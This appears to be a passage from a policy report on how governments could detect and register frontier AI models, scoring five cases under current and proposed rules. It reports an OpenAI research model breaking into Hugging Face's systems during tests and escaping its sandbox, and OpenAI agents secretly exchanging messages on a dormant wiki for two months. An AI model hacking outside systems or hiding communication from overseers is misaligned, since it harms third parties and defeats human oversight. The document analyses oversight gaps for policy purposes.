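| Cloud customer checks | Cloud providers | Customers renting thousands of chips for weeks | Developers with their own hardware |
| Power use and satellite images | Utilities, satellite companies | New or unusually busy data centres | Which models run inside |
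| Public trackers | Epoch AI and similar groups | Released models with no entry | Models that nobody has announced |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | In-house models and deliberate falsehoods | Projects whose staff stay silent |
| Business customers | Companies that buy AI | Unregistered models on sale | In-house models |

Chip records are most useful for ruling companies out. A company with 500 of the chips in the earlier example could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at 40 percent utilisation, which is below the EU threshold. A company with 25,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶. If its registered models account for only a third of that, it may have used the rest to run experiments and serve customers, or to train several unregistered models. Even a perfect chip count would not show which.

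The chip count has large gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Google also designs its own chips and uses many of them itself, so officials may have no outside sale to find.

Cloud providers know who pays for their chips, how many each customer uses and for how long. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training large models with potentially dangerous uses. A customer could still divide a training run among several accounts or rent through a shell company. Providers should therefore look for accounts that start and stop together, and governments would need to compare reports from different providers.

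Power use is harder to hide. With cooling and other equipment, each chip might need 1.4 kilowatts, so 25,000 chips would draw about 35 megawatts, as much as a small town. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest data centres. Images can also contradict a company's paperwork. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15.

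But the same 35 megawatts would be only 3.5 percent of the load at a one-gigawatt site. A utility might detect a very large run from the swings in power draw that occur when thousands of chips pause and restart together. But operators often smooth these swings with batteries, and even a utility that detected the run could not tell whether it was producing a new model or an update to a registered one.

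Public trackers can help officials find the simplest omission, a model on sale with no entry. An official can compare Epoch AI's list with the register in an afternoon. Trackers sometimes find models before they are announced, because developers test them under false names. In April 2025, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared as Quasar Alpha, with no named developer, on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. An incident may also reveal a model, but outsiders may depend on the developer to explain what happened. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

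A whistleblower is often the only source of information about an in-house model on the developer's own chips. California requires employers to keep anonymous reporting channels and forbids retaliation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections cover employees responsible for safety risks, so they might not cover an engineer who schedules training runs and would notice an unregistered one. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, as Gao notes.

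Governments could also pay for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. That reward would not compensate them for losing their careers.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers, requiring businesses to verify that a frontier model is registered before using it. The government could also fine developers a percentage of their turnover. The check takes a customer almost no effort if the registry has a public search page, and it gives the developer's sales staff a reason to want the model registered. But many companies buy AI inside other software and don't know which model it uses, so the duty would have to apply to the software seller as well. It would also be nearly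 impossible to enforce against people who download an open-weight model and run it privately.

### Fines and access to the market

A fine changes a company's decision only if the company expects to pay it. If the chance of detection is one in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation has an expected cost of $100,000. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule when disclosing would expose it to greater liability, for example under copyright law. The same reasoning applies to a registry entry that would reveal a breach of export controls.

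The penalty for filing a wrong figure also shouldn't be much higher than the penalty for not filing, because that would give a developer that is unsure of its figure a reason to stay off the register. Developers should be able to correct honest mistakes without a fine, and the heaviest penalties should go to those that hide a model on purpose.

Small countries can put more pressure on developers by suspending their sales than by fining them. South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large developer. A company that earned $50 million a year in a small country would lose about $4 million in sales during a one-month suspension, and customers might switch to a competitor for good. The suspension could apply to the company's public products even if it uses the unregistered model only in-house.

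Italy has tried this under its privacy law. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty, which OpenAI appealed. The same tool worked less well against DeepSeek in January 2025. The authority ordered a block after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

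A suspension also hurts the country's own hospitals and businesses, which may depend on the product. The threat is more credible if the government begins by excluding the developer from public contracts, then stops new sales, and cuts off existing customers only as a last resort. Several small countries that agreed to suspend a product together would have more influence over the developer, which would find it harder to play them against one another.

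### Abilities gained without a large training run

None of the physical evidence, whether export records, power bills or satellite images, would reveal a model that became more dangerous with little additional training, because that training would look like the developer's everyday work. Using 500 chips for two weeks to teach an existing model to find software flaws would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent utilisation, roughly a four-hundredth of the American threshold, and the chips would draw less than a megawatt.

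A model can gain abilities from better tools or more time on each problem while the fingerprint of its weights stays the same. A tester could discover these abilities only by retesting a model that had already passed, this time with the new tools. Registries should therefore schedule some repeat tests at random instead of waiting for the developer to report a new version.

Finding or checking models that developers use only in-house depends on access that most governments do not have. A few engineers might improve such a model over several weeks without buying chips or releasing a product. Unless one of them reports the work, outsiders may first learn of it from a cyberattack involving the model.

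## A trial on five kinds of model

Five cases can test what a federation of registries would see. One is an unreleased OpenAI model that outsiders learned of in July 2026 because it had broken into another company's systems. The others are GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells worldwide; Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public after its launch; Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations; and a hypothetical fine-tune by a small firm.

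The trial applies the rules in force on January 1, 2027, when laws in New York and Illinois take effect. It treats all five kinds of model as if those rules had applied from the start of training. Most filings are secret, so whether an entry exists is usually inferred from the law and from what the company has published.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out between August 26, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it "upcoming", and September 14, when Forlini reported the Midas Project's complaint about it. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train either model, but both are presumably far above the EU threshold, which GPT-4.5 had passed in early 2025.

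The European Commission therefore probably has an entry. Its starting date is harder to infer, because the Commission treats successive stages of a model's development as one model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra with further training, OpenAI's notification from the summer or earlier may cover both. The Commission would then learn what had changed from an updated Model Report around the November release. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a new model, OpenAI had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run would cross the threshold.

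The entry would contain the company, the model's name and the compute figure, and the Model Report would add test results and safeguards. Neither has to include the date OpenAI's staff began using the model. Only the Commission could read them, unless it had a confidentiality arrangement with a foreign regulator. California would get a public transparency report at release, New York would list OpenAI but not the model, and South Korea would hold safety results if the model met its criteria.

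US federal officials probably know more than any registry records. OpenAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the White House had told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. Officials evidently knew that such models were coming, but no other government has a right to their information.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. China's regulator presumably had Moonshot's filing by October 22, since companies must file before launch. The public entry may list only the name "Kimi" if the regulator treated the new version as an update to a service already on its list.

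An EU entry depends on whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which outsiders do not know. If it did, the EU's duties applied from November 4, when Europeans could download the weights, or from October 23 if Moonshot sold access in Europe at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies that include OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

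The American states would probably add little. New York would list Moonshot only if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million and it developed or operated the model partly in New York. California requires even a developer that meets only the compute threshold to publish a high-level transparency report, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains. But that threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the state would struggle to enforce the requirement against a company in Beijing.

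After November 4, any government could download Kimi and run its own tests, which made it easier to examine than any other model in the trial except the fine-tune built on it. For the twelve days before that, officials abroad had only Moonshot's statements and what they could learn through the public service. The change to open weights also ended Moonshot's control over who could run the model, and probably no registry would have recorded the change.

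### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a little over 40 organisations in April 2026. An EU entry depends on whether this put the model on the European market. If one of the organisations was in the EU and used the model there, it probably did, and Anthropic should have notified the Commission before April. If all of them were American, Anthropic could argue that it had no obligations to the EU.

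The Commission knew about the model, since Anthropic had announced it, but officials did not have access. By May 11 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and the talks were still at an early stage, according to Sharecast News (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without being pressed. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed", IAPP reported. Under the rules of January 2027, the office can demand access.

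According to CSIS, the US federal directive of June 12 blocked access to Mythos for anyone who was not a US citizen. A registry entry filed in April would have been wrong about who could use the model by June 13, unless Anthropic had a duty to update it.

California would have a public report from April, because giving a model to outside organisations for their own work probably counts as deployment. CAISI may have test results under its agreement with Anthropic. New York would list only the company.

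### OpenAI's unreleased research model

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. During security tests in July, one of these models led the break-in at Hugging Face, with some help from the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew that the model existed |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI starts the training runs; a team notices warning signs in late May | OpenAI |
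| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its model to the break-in | OpenAI |
| July 20 or 21 (inferred) | OpenAI briefs the European Commission | OpenAI and the Commission |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its first account | Everyone |

Law enforcement learned of the attack before OpenAI could have told them about the model. According to CyberScoop, Hugging Face had reported the break-in without knowing which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after someone had notified the FBI.

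Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI informed them before going public. This conflicts with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU found out from a blog post. The difference is small in practice, because OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and published on July 21, so the Commission had about a day's notice at most.

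The law probably did not require OpenAI to register the model anywhere. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the AI Act exempts testing before market release and ties the duty to report serious incidents to market access. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. One argument for that conclusion is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that it is on sale in Europe and carries reporting duties. That argument would not apply if the research model had acted alone.

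OpenAI's description of the model also changed. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. The change matters legally because a developer has to notify the EU early about a model it is preparing for sale but can claim the exemption for a research prototype. Nobody outside OpenAI could check which description had been true in May.

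California's emergency services office told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

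The state's attorney general then used ordinary legal powers, subpoenaing the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and suing it in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Those powers help investigate a known incident, but a prosecutor cannot subpoena records about a model without knowing that it exists.

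The only regular filing that might have covered the model is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, a requirement that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes from the statute. A summary for the second quarter could have mentioned the model in early July, if OpenAI had assessed its risks by then and regarded testing as internal use. The next summary would have arrived after September 30, ten weeks after the public announcement. Neither summary had to name the model. New York's version would probably have produced the same result on the same facts.

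All these routes also depend on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a dormant German wiki for two months, and outside researchers noticed before OpenAI did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has since received a report but would not say when it arrived.

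### A fine-tune from a small country

Suppose a security firm in a country of four million people, outside the EU and with no AI registration law, downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 9, 2026. The firm trains the model to find flaws in banking software, using 500 chips for two weeks and about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Its staff start using the trained model on December 1, and three local banks buy access on January 11, 2027.

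No current registry would have an entry for this model. The firm sells nothing in the EU, offers nothing to the Chinese public and does no business in the American states. Even if it had customers in the EU, it would probably escape the duties on models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Kimi took 10²⁵ operations to train, the firm used about a fourteenth of that amount.

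If the firm's own country had a law like Vietnam's, its registry might record the product. Officials would learn that three banks had bought a security tool, but they would connect it to Kimi only if the form had a field for the parent model.

### The scores under the present rules

Each case can score up to two points on each measure:

- **Coverage:** two if a registry very probably has an entry for the model, one if that is doubtful.
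- **Timeliness:** two if officials have the entry before outsiders can use the model or hear of it, one if it arrives around release or its date is unclear.
- **Comparability:** two if the entry uses shared fields and codes, one if officials could match and compare some official records by hand.
- **Accuracy:** two if outsiders can test the main claims for themselves, one if they can check only some of them.
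- **Access:** two if several governments can read the full entry, one if a single government can and the others see only public fragments.

A model without an entry scores zero throughout. Where an entry is doubtful, the other four scores assume that it exists.

| Case | Coverage | Timeliness | Comparability | Accuracy | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
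| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI's research model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-country fine-tune | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17 of 50 |

Kimi gets full marks for accuracy because its weights are public, not because of China's filing system. It gets none for comparability because the public Chinese entry has no compute figure or test result to compare with an EU entry. No case scores two on access. The scores are judgments, and the total would change by several points if, for example, it turned out that Anthropic had notified the Commission about Mythos Preview.

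### Two changes to the rules

The first change would make every registry that records models use the same core fields and model codes. Thresholds, triggers and secrecy rules would stay as they are. The second would keep the existing forms but have each of these registries require the developers it already covers to file for every model above its threshold within two weeks of the model's first internal use.

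| Case | Present rules | Shared core fields | Duty from first internal use | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| OpenAI's research model | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Small-country fine-tune | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 17 | 21 | 27 | 32 |

Shared fields raise the comparability score to two for the three models that already have an entry or may have one. They don't help with the other two, because nobody has to register those models.

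An earlier trigger raises the timeliness score to two for the same three models. It also removes the doubt about Mythos Preview, since the duty no longer depends on whether Anthropic put the model on the European market. Most of the gain comes from OpenAI's research model, which gets two points each for coverage and timeliness and one each for comparability and access, but still none for accuracy. Even METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI let investigate, agreed to study only 18 days and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

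The new trigger therefore helps more, adding ten points where the other change adds four. Weighting all the measures equally probably understates the difference, because the measures other than coverage matter only if an entry exists. If coverage counted double, the difference would grow from six points to nine.

However, the result depends on what counts as internal use. The date field suggested for the shared form counts it from the first day that anyone outside the team that built and tested a model could use it for ordinary work. OpenAI's research model was in testing, so it may never have reached that day. In that case it would score zero again, and the two changes would tie at 21 points. The table uses a broader trigger, the first day a model can act on the company's own computer systems, including during tests. OpenAI would then have had to file between mid-May and mid-July, depending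 on when it started this model's training run. The latest of those dates is after the break-in began but a week before the public announcement.

A registry entry could have shortened the search for the attacker, though it would not have stopped the attack. Officials with a list of in-house models could have started calling developers on July 16, when Hugging Face said it did not know which model had broken in, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

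In New York, shared fields could help about as much as the new trigger, but only because the state's registration duty already covers developing a frontier model as well as operating one. The registration form currently covers only the company. If DIGIT added the core fields for each model, the research model might appear on the form, provided it took more than 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI developed or operated it partly in New York.

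### What other cases would show

The new trigger's whole lead comes from one case. Across the three models that had users outside the company, each change adds four points. A trial on five models like Kimi would favour shared fields by ten points to five, and one on five models like Astra would end in a tie.

How the two changes compare across all frontier models depends on how many models never leave their developers, which nobody outside the developers knows. If 30 of every 100 resembled the research model and the other 70 gained as much as the three released models did on average, shared fields would add about 93 points and the new trigger about 273. If only one in 100 never left its developer, the fields would add 132 points and the trigger 138, and governments might reasonably start with the fields because they are easier to agree on.

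OpenAI's research model is also an unusual example of an in-house model. The public knows about it because it attacked a company and the company noticed. OpenAI trained other models in the same weeks and has said little about them. Model 2, which Anthropic staff use heavily for coding, would be a more typical choice. Even the narrow definition of internal use would cover it, so if Model 2 replaced the research model, the new trigger would do best under either definition.

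The fine-tune scores zero in every column because both changes affect only existing registries, and none of them covers the firm. This is the one case where a small country's own registry could add a model that nobody else would record. The registry would have to select models by what they can do, since a compute threshold low enough to catch a two-week training run on 500 chips would also catch many harmless models. Other governments would need only a short form with the parent model and the result of one hacking test to know what somebody had made from Kimi.
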